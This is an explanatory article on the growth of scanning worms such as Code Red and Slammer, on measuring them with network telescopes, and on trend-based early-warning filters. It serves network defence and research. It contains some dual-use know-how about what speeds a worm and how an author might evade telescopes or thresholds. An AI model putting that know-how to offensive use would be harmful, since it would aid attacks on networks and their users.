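# Rate-based detection and throttling of internet worms, and what carries over to AI agents

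## How scanning worms grow: Code Red and Slammer

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without a person's help. John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto coined the name in 1982 for a set of harmless maintenance programs, after a "tapeworm" in a John Brunner novel. Harmful worms drew wide notice in November 1988, when Robert T. Morris released one that infected several thousand machines. It disrupted communication across the internet, according to *Internet Quarantine* by Moore, Shannon and colleagues.

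A worm must contact new machines to spread, and it usually has to contact a great many because most addresses lead to nothing it can infect. Defenders can look for this burst of new contacts or limit it. How much time either measure gives them depends on how fast the worm grows. Researchers know worm growth best from two outbreaks, Code Red version 2 in July 2001 and Slammer in January 2003. It is also the obvious comparison for measurements published in 2026 of how behaviour spreads among networked AI agents (language models that act through tools and may exchange messages).

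### Addresses, ports and packets

A machine on the internet has an IP address. Both worms used IPv4, in which an address is a 32-bit number, so there are 2^32 possible addresses, or about 4.3 billion. A port number identifies which program on the machine receives the traffic. Web servers conventionally use port 80, and the Microsoft database service that Slammer exploited used port 1434.

Code Red and Slammer both sent data in packets, but they used different protocols. Code Red used TCP, which opens every connection with a handshake. The sender transmits a short packet called a SYN, the receiver answers with a SYN-ACK, and the sender confirms with an ACK before any content is sent. If no machine exists at the address, no answer comes, and the sender waits until a timer runs out. Slammer used UDP, which has no handshake, so the sender can transmit content immediately without checking whether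 it arrives.

A scan is one attempt by an infected machine to reach a possible victim. Both worms scanned at random. Each copy generated random 32-bit numbers without pause and used each one as an address to scan. Roughly 360,000 machines on the internet were vulnerable to Code Red, so only about one address in 12,000 led to a victim. The usual figure for Slammer is 75,000 machines, or about one address in 57,000.

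### The logistic equation

Stuart Staniford, president of the security firm Silicon Defense, worked out the mathematics of this process within hours of the Code Red outbreak. He posted it to a security mailing list as *Code-Red* (Staniford, 2001), warning that it was "late night, hasty math", but it has held up well.

Let N be the number of vulnerable machines, i the fraction of them that the worm has infected so far, and r the number of scans that one infected machine sends per unit of time. At any moment iN machines are scanning. Each scan lands on a vulnerable and still healthy machine with probability N(1 − i)/2^32. So in a short time dt the number of new infections is

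N di = iN × r × N(1 − i)/2^32 × dt

Dividing both sides by N and by dt, and writing β for rN/2^32, gives

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

This is the logistic equation, which epidemiologists had long used for diseases in a well-mixed population. The growth rate β is the number of new infections that each infected machine causes per unit of time while nearly all victims are still healthy. (Staniford called it K and estimated it from data; Moore, Shannon and colleagues give the formula in terms of r and N.) The solution is

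i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which the worm holds half of the vulnerable machines.

The curve has three phases. While i is small, the factor 1 − i is close to 1 and the infected population grows exponentially, by a factor of e^(βt) in time t, so it doubles every ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β. Growth is fastest in the middle phase, when i is one half. The product i(1 − i) then peaks at 1/4, and the worm infects βN/4 more machines per unit of time. In the last phase, most scans that reach a vulnerable machine hit one that is already infected, so growth slows.

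For most of an outbreak, the curve of infections looks flat. Going from one infected machine to half of 360,000 takes between 17 and 18 doublings, and after the first ten the worm has infected only about a thousand machines. An observer who could detect the exponential growth at that stage would do so before most of the infections had happened.

β depends on the scan rate r and the vulnerable population N only through their product, so halving r slows a worm exactly as much as halving N. Limiting connections can therefore, in principle, slow a worm as much as a patching campaign would, without anyone having to know what the flaw is.

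Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, named this the random constant spread model and listed its simplifications. It assumes that N stays fixed, so nobody patches or switches off a machine, and that every infected machine scans uniformly random targets at the same rate, regardless of its processor or connection. It also ignores firewalls. The equation describes average behaviour, but chance affects how fast a worm spreads while it has only a few copies. Moore, Shannon and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a Code Red-like worm. After four hours, it had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, but 80% at the 95th percentile of runs. Rohloff and Basar later worked out conditions under which modellers can safely ignore some of this randomness, which matters in practice because many worm detectors rely on the deterministic equation.

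### Recovery, R and the epidemic threshold

In the logistic equation no machine ever recovers, so every outbreak ends with all N machines infected, whatever the value of β. In practice, administrators reboot, patch and unplug machines. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) discusses the classical way to include this, the Kermack-McKendrick model, in which infected machines leave circulation at a rate γ and stay immune afterwards. If s is the fraction of machines that are vulnerable and still healthy, the infected fraction i changes at the rate βis − γi, so it grows only while βs is larger than γ.

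Epidemiologists usually express this through the reproduction number R, the average number of others that one infected machine infects before something stops it. Early in an outbreak, an infected machine causes β infections per unit of time for an average time of 1/γ, so R = β/γ. The epidemic threshold is R = 1. Below it, each generation of infections is smaller than the one before, and the outbreak dies out. An outbreak with R above 1 can keep growing, though chance may still end it while it is small.

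*Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, simulates a worm with 360,000 vulnerable machines and a rate of 10 scans a second. These values put β at 0.05 a minute, or one new infection per infected machine every 20 minutes. Every healthy machine on the internet then blocks each infected one after a fixed delay. This contained the worm only if the delay was under 20 minutes, the threshold at which β times the infectious time reaches 1.

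Judging how urgent an outbreak is requires both R, which has no unit of time, and the generation interval, the time from an infection to the further infections it causes. With an R of 2, ten generations multiply the outbreak about a thousandfold, which takes under two hours if the generation interval is ten minutes and ten days if it is a day. If nobody ever cleans the infected machines, a cap on their scan rate lengthens the interval but doesn't change how many machines are eventually infected. The same cap combined with prompt cleaning can push R below 1.

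### Code Red, 19 July 2001

On 18 June 2001 the security firm eEye published a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. A worm that exploited the flaw appeared in the second week of July but spread poorly. Its random-number generator started from the same seed on every machine, so all copies worked through the same lists of addresses and kept hitting machines that were already infected or immune. At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, a version with a random seed began to spread. It grew exponentially because each copy scanned its own random list, whereas the first version had grown slowly and roughly linearly. The rest of the code was almost unchanged, so comparing the two versions is close to a controlled experiment on the logistic model.

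In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted the victims by recording scans that arrived at unused addresses. They found that the worm infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, with a peak of about 2,000 new infections a minute. With β at 0.03 a minute, the equation gives a similar peak of βN/4, or about 2,700 a minute. A closer comparison is not possible because a filter upstream of their main monitor cut off its data at about the time of the peak.

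The worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC, when its code switched to flooding the White House website with traffic. That attack failed, and Moore and Shannon (2001) note in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* that it was trivial to disable because the code held the site's numeric address instead of its name. Code Red's scans did crash or reboot routers, printers and DSL modems that had web interfaces. One estimate, cited by Moore and colleagues, put the cost of the epidemic and the later strains above $2.6 billion.

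Patching was slow, partly because of the kinds of machines that were infected. Many were home and small-business machines. In August the number of active infections rose at about eight in the morning local time and fell in the evening, so many must have been office computers whose users probably didn't know they were running a web server. From 24 July, Moore and colleagues probed ten thousand of the infected machines each day to see whether they had been patched. Through the end of July, the number of patched machines rose by an average of only 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage. The big increase, from 32% to 64% of machines, came only when the worm started up again on 1 August.

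Estimates differ on how many vulnerable servers Code Red had infected by about 19:00 UTC on 19 July. Staniford concluded that it had found almost all of them, because he read the levelling of the scan counts as saturation. Zou and colleagues put the figure at 60%. Their data run later than his and show the number of scans falling in the last hours before midnight, which the logistic curve cannot reproduce. They explain the fall by adding two effects to the simple model. Administrators were patching and filtering healthy machines as well as infected ones, and the worm's own traffic was congesting routers and lowering r. Their figure also comes from fitting a model, but it seems the better guess because that model reproduces the decline.

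The August outbreak raises a similar difficulty, because a lower β shows that the product rN fell but not which factor was responsible. Staniford and colleagues fitted a β of 0.7 an hour for August, against 1.8 in July. Since the code was the same, they inferred that N had fallen to a little under 40% of its earlier value. The CAIDA measurements fit this badly. CAIDA counted 275,000 infected addresses by midnight on 1 August, about three quarters of the July total, and the patched share was only a third when the outbreak began.

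### Slammer, 25 January 2003

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software for which a patch already existed. The program was 376 bytes long and, with headers, fitted into a single UDP packet of 404 bytes, about a tenth of the size of Code Red. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds (give or take one second) during the first minute. After about three minutes, the infected machines were together sending more than 55 million scans a second, and within ten minutes the worm had infected over 90% of the vulnerable machines.

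The usual count of at least 75,000 victims comes from 74,856 distinct addresses that the same group recorded in the first half hour. The count is a lower bound because mistakes in Slammer's random-number generator limited each copy to part of the address space, so many copies never scanned the networks the researchers were monitoring.

Slammer and Code Red picked their targets in essentially the same way, but they differed in what limited r. Code Red ran about a hundred threads, each of which sent a SYN and then waited until an answer came or a timer expired. Zou and colleagues give the timer as 21 seconds. If every attempt had timed out, the 99 scanning threads would have made 99/21, or 4.7, scans a second between them. Some addresses answered sooner, so the true rate was a little higher. Code Red was latency-limited, which means that the time spent waiting for answers held back its scanning.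 A faster line would hardly have helped, because a SYN is only 40 bytes. More threads would have raised the rate, but Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) note in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that memory and the overhead of switching between threads set a practical limit.

Slammer tested and infected an address with the same packet, so each copy could send packets without waiting for replies, limited mainly by bandwidth. A 100-megabit line can carry some 30,000 of its 404-byte packets a second, and the fastest single machine that Moore and colleagues observed reached 26,000. A 1-megabit line can carry 280, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues. In the early phase, copies across the internet averaged about 4,000 packets a second each, several hundred times Code Red's rate.

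Slammer's heavy use of bandwidth also made its growth depart from the logistic curve, which fits for roughly the first 40 seconds. After that, newly infected machines increasingly shared an outgoing link with machines that had already filled it, so they added no scans. Some networks failed under the load. As i rose, r fell, and so did β, which the equation treats as a constant. At 4,000 scans a second each, 75,000 machines would have produced 300 million scans a second, but the observed peak was less than a fifth of that.

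Slammer carried no destructive code, and congestion did nearly all the damage. A few infected machines could saturate a site's internet connection, and the high volume of small packets sent to constantly changing destinations crashed routers and switches. Press reports described failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network and in the data-entry terminals of the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. The worm also caused flight cancellations and interfered with elections.

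### Checking the published doubling times

With N = 360,000 and r = 358 scans a minute, Code Red has β = 358 × 360,000/2^32 = 0.03 a minute, or 1.8 an hour, and a doubling time of 23 minutes. This matches Staniford's fit exactly, but 358 is also the scan rate obtained by solving the formula for r with β set to 1.8 an hour, so the match proves little. It is somewhat more reassuring that Weaver and colleagues also give about 6 scans a second (360 a minute), though without a derivation.

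Both Slammer papers, however, give Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes, and the slides give 40. Neither paper explains the number, and it is hard to reconcile with the hourly scan counts in Staniford's post. Once the steady background from before the outbreak is subtracted, the counts rise between six- and sevenfold in one hour and 4.4-fold in the next, which means doubling times of about 22 and 28 minutes. A 37-minute doubling time would have produced only a threefold rise per hour. The timing of the outbreak is also evidence against it. If the worm started on a single machine at 10:00 UTC and doubled every 23 minutes, it would have reached half of its victims at about 17:00, the midpoint of Staniford's fitted curve. Doubling every 37 minutes, it would have reached half only after 21:00, when the scan counts had already been level for two hours, unless someone had started it on well over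 a hundred machines at once.

| Basis for Code Red (N = 360,000 where needed) | β per hour | Doubling time, ln 2/β | Time per new infection, 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staniford's fit to the hourly counts | 1.8 | 23 min | 33 min |
| Model curve in the CAIDA paper | 1.6 | 26 min | 37.5 min |
| Equation with 6 scans a second | 1.8 | 23 min | 33 min |
| Equation with 11 scans a second | 3.3 | 12.5 min | 18 min |

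The last column suggests where the published Code Red doubling time of 37 minutes came from. The model curve that Moore and colleagues drew through their data appears to use a growth rate of 1.6 an hour, at which an infected machine takes an average of 37.5 minutes (1/1.6 of an hour) to infect another. The doubling time is shorter because new victims start scanning at once. Mistaking this average time for the doubling time would explain the published figure. No source confirms this, but there is a parallel in the first Slammer report, where Moore and colleagues equate 7 infections per machine per minute with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. That is close to the average time between each machine's infections, 60/7 or 8.6 seconds, but the doubling time at that rate would be 5.9 seconds.

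The row with 11 scans a second, the rate that the CAIDA group observed for Code Red, implies much faster growth than anyone saw. One possible reason is that TCP resends a SYN that gets no answer, so a packet count overstates the number of addresses tried. Whatever the reason, β is proportional to r, so a forecast based on the observed packet rate would have overestimated the growth rate by nearly a factor of two.

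The equation fits Slammer well. With r at 4,000 a second and N at 75,000, β is 0.07 a second and the doubling time is about 10 seconds, compared with the published 8.5. Since 75,000 is a lower bound for N, the calculated time is expected to be too long, and an N of 88,000 would remove the small discrepancy. If the true doubling time was 5.9 seconds, N would have to be about 125,000, which the data do not rule out either.

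### Why filtering came too late

Network operators responded to Slammer quickly. Within an hour, many sites were dropping all UDP packets addressed to port 1434. Conditions for this filter were nearly ideal, since the worm was easy to recognise and little legitimate traffic used that port. (Had the flaw been in ordinary web servers on port 80, the filter might have done more harm than the worm.) The filtering relieved congested links, but Moore and colleagues conclude that it did nothing to limit the spread. By then, almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

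This is unsurprising given the doubling times. Code Red doubled between two and three times in an hour, so a filter applied an hour after someone first noticed the worm could still have protected most of its eventual victims. For Slammer, an hour is more than 400 doubling times. The equation predicts that Slammer would spread from one machine to half of 75,000 in 2 minutes and 40 seconds, and Weaver and colleagues put the window for a useful defence at between 30 seconds and one minute. They also note that a small TCP worm can approach the speed of Slammer, which was a single UDP packet, if it sends each SYN without waiting for an answer to the previous one.

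Speed also makes less common software worth attacking. If 20,000 machines are vulnerable, a worm making 6 scans a second, as Code Red did, takes nearly seven hours to double its infections, which gives administrators a day or more to react. At 4,000 scans a second, the doubling time falls to 37 seconds. Before Slammer, people tended to think that a flaw shared by fewer than 20,000 machines was too rare for a scanning worm to exploit, which was about right at Code Red's speed.

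## Network telescopes: measuring a worm from unused addresses

Nobody can watch the whole internet, so figures such as Slammer's 55 million scans a second are extrapolated from a small part of it. A network telescope is a block of addresses that an organisation owns but has not assigned to any machine, and whose incoming traffic is recorded. A worm that scans at random hits all addresses about equally often, including those in the telescope.

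Nobody has a legitimate reason to send traffic to an unused address, but a good deal arrives anyway. CAIDA, which runs the best-known network telescope at the University of California San Diego, gives the main causes in *The UCSD Network Telescope*. Much of the traffic is scanning, by worms or by people looking for vulnerable machines. Some comes from misconfiguration, such as a mistyped address. The rest is mostly replies to forged packets. Attackers who flood a server often put a random false sender address on each packet, which makes the flood hard to block. The server replies to those addresses, some of which belong to the telescope.

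With TCP, analysts can easily tell these replies from scans because, of the two, only a scan starts with a SYN. During the Code Red outbreak, researchers counted every SYN sent to port 80 at a nonexistent address as a scan by the worm.

### From a sample to the whole internet

A random scan hits a telescope of n addresses with probability p = n/2^32. A /8 is a block of 2^24 addresses that share their first 8 bits, and a /16 is a block of 2^16 addresses that share their first 16. So p is 1/256 for a /8 and 1/65,536 for a /16.

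Researchers estimate the global scan rate by dividing the telescope's count by p. At Slammer's peak, a /16 would have received about 840 packets a second. A count of that size varies randomly by about 29 either way, or 3.5%, so even a small telescope gives a good estimate once many machines are scanning. In *Network Telescopes*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004) fitted the logistic curve to simulated scan counts and recovered the right parameters even with a 256-address telescope.

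Scan counts give only the product of r and N, though, not the number of infected machines. Researchers need the list of source addresses to count the machines, and a telescope takes time to collect it.

### Time to first sight

Suppose an infected machine sends r scans a second. The chance that k scans in a row all miss the telescope is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one has hit it by time T is

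P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^(rT) ≈ 1 − e^(−prT)

On average, the machine needs 1/p scans to hit the telescope, which takes 1/(pr) seconds. At 10 scans a second, that is 26 seconds for a /8, 1.8 hours for a /16, 19 days for a block of 256 addresses, and more than 13 years for a single address.

The wait varies a lot around these averages. Reaching a 95% chance of detection takes about three times the average, or 77 seconds on a /8 and five and a half hours on a /16. An operator who wants five scans from the same source before ruling out a stray packet waits five times as long on average.

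The same formula helps to date an infection. On a /8, there is a 99% chance that a machine scanning at this rate began no more than two minutes before its first recorded scan. The end of an infection is harder to date, because a machine that is still scanning may miss the telescope for several minutes by chance. If an observer with a /8 treats five minutes without a scan as the end, Moore and colleagues calculate that the observer should expect to count one week-long infection as two at rates up to about 8.4 scans a second, and many Code Red machines were slower than that.

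### Why the list of sources lags

A wait of 1.8 hours is a serious problem if the worm doubles every 23 minutes. Let I be the true number of infected machines and C the number on the telescope's list. Each of the I − C missing machines joins the list at a rate of pr. While the worm grows exponentially, the list soon grows at the same rate β as the outbreak, so βC = pr(I − C). Since pr is rn/2^32 and β is rN/2^32, this gives

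C/I = pr/(pr + β) = n/(n + N)

The worm's scan rate doesn't affect the share of infected machines a telescope lists during the growth phase, because a faster worm hits the telescope sooner but also infects new machines sooner by the same factor. The share depends on the telescope's size relative to the vulnerable population. For Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines, a /8 would list 98% of the infected machines during the growth phase and a /16 only 15%. The /16's list would grow at the same rate as the outbreak but run about an hour behind it. Later, as the worm runs out of victims, the list catches up, which also distorts the shape of the curve.

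Zou, Gong and colleagues (2005), in *The Monitoring and Early Detection of Internet Worms*, worked out how to recover the true number from the list. Suppose the telescope reports at regular intervals and each infected machine sends η scans per interval. The chance that at least one of them hits the telescope is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^η

At time t the list holds C_t of the I_t infected machines. Each missing machine has a chance q of appearing in the next interval, so on average

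C_(t+1) = C_t + q(I_t − C_t)

Solving for I_t gives the correction:

I_t = C_t + (C_(t+1) − C_t)/q

Each new address on the list therefore stands for 1/q machines that were missing from it. The estimate is only one interval behind the data, so an operator can use it during the outbreak.

The operator does need to know r, which is hard to measure with a telescope because it receives so few scans from any one machine. Zou and colleagues suggest measuring r at the exits of local networks, where a monitor can observe most of the scans an infected machine inside sends out.

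They tested the correction on a simulated Code Red outbreak with an average of 358 scans a minute, one-minute intervals and a telescope of two /16 blocks. These values make q 1.1%, so each new address stands for about 92 machines. The formula assumes that all machines scan at the same rate, but to make the test harder, they drew the rates from a normal distribution. The uncorrected list was far off, while the corrected estimate stayed close to the true number until the last phase of the outbreak. The formula then undercounted the machines still missing from the list, because most were slow scanners with a lower chance of appearing than q. In runs where all machines scanned at the same rate, the estimate stayed accurate to the end. The error would be larger for Slammer, whose scan rates ranged from about 17 a second on a dial-up modem to 26,000 a second.

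With a smaller telescope, the simulated estimate was still right on average but noisier, because each new address represents more infected machines. At the same scan rate, with 10,000 machines infected, a telescope of two /16 blocks would have listed about 2,700 of them and would be adding about 80 a minute. That 80 typically varies by about 9 by chance, and since each new address represents 92 machines, the estimate is off by about 800. A telescope an eighth of the size would add only 13 addresses a minute, each representing more than 700 machines. Its typical error would be about 2,600 machines, or a quarter of the true number.

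### Where the estimates go wrong

The correction assumes that every infected machine will eventually hit the telescope, which was false for Slammer because its random-number generator was faulty. The worm computed each address from the previous one by multiplying and adding, a standard method that runs through all 2^32 numbers before repeating if it is implemented correctly. In Slammer, the numbers fell into separate loops, and each copy of the worm stayed in the loop it started in. The last two bits of the address's first byte never changed within a copy, so each copy could reach at most a quarter of the internet's /8 blocks.

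A complete list of victims would have required monitored addresses in every loop. The loops affected the estimate of the global scan rate much less, as Moore and colleagues explain in their Slammer paper. A copy's chance of starting in a given loop was proportional to the loop's length, so all the copies together covered the address space about evenly. The figure of 55 million scans a second is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 75,000 machines.

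Other worms were designed to scan some addresses more than others. Code Red II, a different worm from Code Red despite its name, sent only one scan in eight to a fully random address and mostly targeted addresses close to that of the infected machine. A telescope therefore receives an eighth as many scans from a machine with a distant address as it would if the worm scanned uniformly, and far more from machines with nearby addresses. Analysts can correct for this if they have the worm's code. Without it, they cannot distinguish a worm that scans part of the address space from one that scans all of it at a higher rate.

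Blaster, which spread in 2003, scanned addresses in sequence from a starting point. At Code Red's speed, a copy would need almost 23 years to scan all of IPv4, so most copies would never reach a telescope made of a single block of addresses. If the telescope's 65,536 addresses were instead spaced evenly across the internet, each copy would reach one about every three hours, the same average wait as for a random scanner. Zou and colleagues therefore recommend spreading monitored addresses as widely as possible.

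Changing addresses cause the opposite error. Many providers assign addresses temporarily, so an infected machine can appear on the list several times under different addresses. A cumulative list also includes machines that have since been repaired. Neither effect matters much over a few minutes, but over several days the list may become too long, even though the telescope has missed some of the victims.

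Telescopes can also fail when the data matter most. The best record of Slammer's early growth came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, which logged every packet it received. The record broke off about 2 minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak, shortly before the worm reached its full scan rate. Moore and colleagues call this a transient failure in data collection and don't say whether the traffic caused it. Their other records were sampled, which made them too imprecise for such short periods.

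CAIDA's funding proposal *Curated AI-ready Network telescope datasets for Internet Security (CANIS)* describes a failure at the San Diego telescope in February 2025. Traffic from the United States surged to about 6 gigabits a second for 23 minutes and overwhelmed the recording system. Traffic from other countries appeared to fall at the same time, probably because the system was dropping packets. It bundled many packets into one large frame before storing them, so each lost frame could contain hundreds. CAIDA counted 166 similar surges in 2024.

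### Telescopes in 2025 and 2026

Unused addresses have become valuable. By the end of 2021 the regional registries had essentially run out of unallocated IPv4 addresses, and networks now buy addresses from one another, as APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026) describes. The San Diego telescope originally used a /8 belonging to the amateur radio community, which sold a quarter of it to a cloud provider in 2019. Radio amateurs use parts of the rest.

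*Through a Smaller Lens*, a February 2026 paper by Degen, Kempen and colleagues, compares what remains of the San Diego telescope with two others, run by the research network operators Merit in the United States and SURF in the Netherlands. Over about ten years, San Diego's monitored space shrank by 34% and Merit's by 96%. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the formulas above to the telescopes' address counts.

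| Telescope | Addresses monitored | Share of IPv4 | Average wait at 10 scans a second | Infected machines listed during growth, N = 360,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full /8, for comparison | 16.8 million | 1 in 256 | 26 s | 98% |
| San Diego, 2025 | 10.9 million | 1 in 394 | 39 s | 97% |
| Merit, 2025 | 476,000 | 1 in 9,000 | 15 min | 57% |
| SURF, 2025 | 66,300 | 1 in 65,000 | 1.8 h | 16% |

The San Diego telescope could still count the victims of another worm like Code Red almost as well as before. But CAIDA's page still gives the telescope's old share of addresses, 1 in 256, and anyone who used that figure would underestimate the global scan rate by about a third. The operator also has to keep track of which addresses are in use. In 2023, researchers found unexpected traffic in the data, and gaps where they expected traffic, after the telescope's filters no longer matched the list of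 assigned blocks.

Degen and colleagues cite a thousandfold increase in background traffic at the San Diego telescope between 2002 and 2022, even though the telescope was shrinking. In their one-hour samples from April 2025, it received between 3.3 and 4.4 billion packets. All three telescopes received roughly 300 to 450 packets an hour for each address. At its height, Code Red sent each address about two scans an hour, and Slammer about 46, so either worm would now disappear in the total. An analyst who looked at one port at a time might still notice it, since the background is spread over many ports, but would have to separate it from routine scanning of the same port.

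Much of that scanning is fast and covers the whole internet. Degen and colleagues took one /16 block from each telescope and found that about 37% of the source addresses hit all three blocks within an hour. A random scanner would need about 74 scans a second to do this with 95% probability, more than ten times Code Red's rate. But some sources seem to avoid the San Diego telescope, whose blocks recorded at least a fifth fewer sources per address than blocks of the same size elsewhere. A worm's author could also avoid a well-known telescope, which is another reason to spread monitored addresses widely.

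Whether small telescopes are good enough depends on the measurement. Degen and colleagues consider scattered small blocks a viable alternative for many purposes, because they pick up many of the same sources if given more time. The San Diego telescope took five minutes to record traffic from a tenth of the internet's separately run networks, while Merit took two hours and SURF took twelve. During a worm outbreak, small telescopes should still track the growth in scans, if background traffic doesn't obscure it, but they would detect many of the infected machines too late for anyone to act.

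Researchers have also tried renting addresses from cloud companies. In April 2025 a team working with CAIDA recorded two weeks of background traffic at five providers at once. But rented addresses receive packets meant for their previous users, so they don't give a clean baseline.

IPv6, the successor to IPv4, is a more basic problem for telescopes. Its addresses have 128 bits, and a single local network usually has 2^64 of them. At 4,000 scans a second, a machine would take about 146 million years to try every address on that one network. Random scanning is therefore useless to a worm. It would have to find victims through other sources, such as public lists of machines or addresses stored on infected machines. These sources rarely lead to unused addresses, so a telescope that only waits for traffic would record very little of the worm.

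In its annual report for 2025, CAIDA (2026) calls traditional detection based on scanning infeasible in IPv6 and describes a telescope designed to attract scanners instead. Its operators announced routes to the unused addresses, put some on lists that scanners use, and obtained web certificates for them. The telescope captured the largest volume of unsolicited IPv6 traffic in the published literature. But the scanners found these addresses because the operators had advertised them, so p is unknown and the counts can't be scaled up to the whole internet.

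## Early warning from the growth trend

A telescope may record a new worm's first scans within minutes, but they are hard to tell from background traffic at first. The simplest alarm goes off when the number of scans passes a fixed threshold. Every new scanning campaign or burst of misdirected traffic sets it off if the threshold is low, but a high threshold delays the alarm until the worm has already spread widely.

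Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, proposed detecting worms by how their traffic grows, which the 2005 version of the paper calls "detecting the trend, not the burst". A worm that scans random addresses spreads exponentially at a constant rate β while most vulnerable machines are still uninfected. Other surges in traffic tend to jump and then level off or fall. Their system therefore starts estimating β when traffic jumps, and raises the alarm only if the estimate settles at a positive constant.

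### The algorithm

A central server collects scan counts from all the monitored addresses at regular intervals and treats each TCP or UDP port separately.

1. The operator sets a threshold for each port. In the simulations it is twice the average count on a normal day.
2. If the count stays above the threshold for three intervals in a row, the server activates a Kalman filter.
3. After each further interval, the server subtracts the normal background from the count, and the filter updates its estimate of β.
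4. If the estimate settles around a positive value, the operator concludes that a worm is spreading. If it converges to zero or oscillates around zero, the surge had some other cause.

For this purpose, the estimate only has to be positive and fairly steady, even if it is inaccurate. But Zou and colleagues judge from graphs when it has settled, and give no numerical test. Anyone automating the method would have to decide how much fluctuation to allow and for how long, and the false alarm rate would depend on this choice.

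### The Kalman filter and three growth models

A Kalman filter estimates a quantity that nobody can measure directly from a series of noisy measurements. At each step it predicts the next measurement from its current estimate, and then corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − prediction)

The fraction K is large at first, when the estimate is uncertain, and K shrinks as measurements accumulate, so after half an hour of data an unusual measurement from one minute has little effect. Because β is constant in the early phase, the filter amounts to fitting a line by least squares and updating the fit every minute.

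The prediction requires a model of growth, and Zou and colleagues compared three. In the table, I_t is the number of infected machines after t intervals and β is the growth rate per interval. (They use the letter α for it.)

| Model | Equation | Random error as the worm grows |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | I_t = (1 + β)I_(t−1) − (β/N)I_(t−1)² | May increase |
| Exponential | I_t = (1 + β)I_(t−1) | Stays about the same |
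| Logarithmic | ln I_t = ln I_0 + βt | Decreases |

The server has only scan counts, but these are on average proportional to I_t. On a logarithmic scale, a constant factor shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. The filter can therefore estimate β even when the worm's scan rate, the size of the telescope and the time of the first infection are unknown.

The logarithmic model gave by far the best estimates. Taking logarithms turns the random error in a count into a percentage of that count, and the percentage falls as the worm's traffic increases, so Zou and colleagues gave the newest counts more weight. They also tried a filter that allows for correlations between successive errors, but it had more parameters to estimate and took longer to settle.

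The logarithmic model ignores saturation, so it underestimates β once the worm starts to run out of vulnerable hosts to infect. The epidemic model doesn't have this problem. Zou and colleagues recommend running both filters side by side.

### The simulated Code Red outbreak

The main test uses the simulated Code Red outbreak described earlier, starting from ten infected machines. The telescope now covers 2^20 addresses, equal to sixteen /16 blocks, and reports every minute. To set the background level, Zou and colleagues scaled up Dave Goldsmith's counts of port 80 scans on one /16, which he had posted to a mailing list in July 2001. This gave an average of 29.5 scans a minute and a threshold of 59.

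In the run they describe in detail, the count exceeded 59 in minutes 126, 127 and 128, which activated the filter. The logarithmic estimate had settled by minute 157, when the worm had infected 0.3% of the vulnerable machines. They report similar results for the other 99 runs.

These numbers are consistent with each other. Each scan has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting this telescope, so the telescope sees about 0.09 scans a minute from an infected machine that sends 358. About 340 infected machines are needed to double the normal traffic and reach the threshold. Starting from ten machines and growing by 3% a minute, the worm infects that many at about minute 119, and it takes a little longer for the count to stay above the threshold three times in a row. At 0.3% infection, 1,080 infected machines add about 94 observed scans a minute to the background.

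An alarm after 29 minutes of filtering is plausible too. The worm's traffic grows by a factor of 2.4 in that time, and each count has a random error of very roughly 20%. The slope of a line fitted to 29 such points is uncertain by about 0.004 a minute, so a true slope of 0.03 a minute is easy to distinguish from zero. The worm would still need more than three hours to infect half of the vulnerable machines.

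The 2003 paper describes what appears to be the same run, with the same three threshold crossings, but uses only the epidemic model. Zou and colleagues claimed that this model detected the worm when the infected share was between 1% (minute 199) and 2% (minute 223). The logarithmic model thus seems to have raised the alarm at least 40 minutes, or nearly two doublings, earlier.

Across 100 runs, luck in the first infections shifted the time the worm took to reach 2% infection between 200 and 258 minutes, but the filter worked about equally well in fast and slow outbreaks. A faster outbreak activates the filter sooner and stands out more from the background. The filter also worked about as well when the worm started with 1,000 infected machines from a prepared list. It came on immediately, and its estimate was steady by minute 69, with 2% infected.

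These results depend on how little background traffic port 80 received in 2001. With the threshold at twice the background, the filter cannot start until the worm produces as much traffic as everything else on the port. A larger telescope doesn't help, because it receives more of both. Goldsmith's network received about one scan per address every 25 days. In 2025, the telescopes described earlier received 300 to 450 packets an hour for each address, across all ports. If only one of those packets an hour went to the worm's port, a worm as slow as Code Red would have to infect 200,000 machines before the filter started. A worm as fast as Slammer would have to infect only 300. An operator with a large telescope and a steady background could set the threshold much closer to the average, but would have to rely on the filter to reject more false starts.

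### Slammer and the choice of interval

For Slammer, Zou and colleagues assumed 100,000 vulnerable machines and an average of 4,000 scans a second, and shortened the interval to one second. They had no data on the background, so they reused the Code Red figures. The simulated worm infected 1% of the vulnerable machines in 45 seconds, and by then the estimate had settled somewhat above the true value. At that growth rate, the worm would infect half of the machines only about 50 seconds later, so only an automatic defence could use the warning.

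One-minute intervals would have been too long here, because the simulated Slammer infected most of its victims in the three minutes that the server would then need to activate the filter. Very short intervals contain too few scans from slow worms. With 0.3% of machines infected in the Code Red run, a one-second interval would contain an average of 1.6 worm scans, and often none. The server would also have to process sixty times as many reports as with one-minute intervals.

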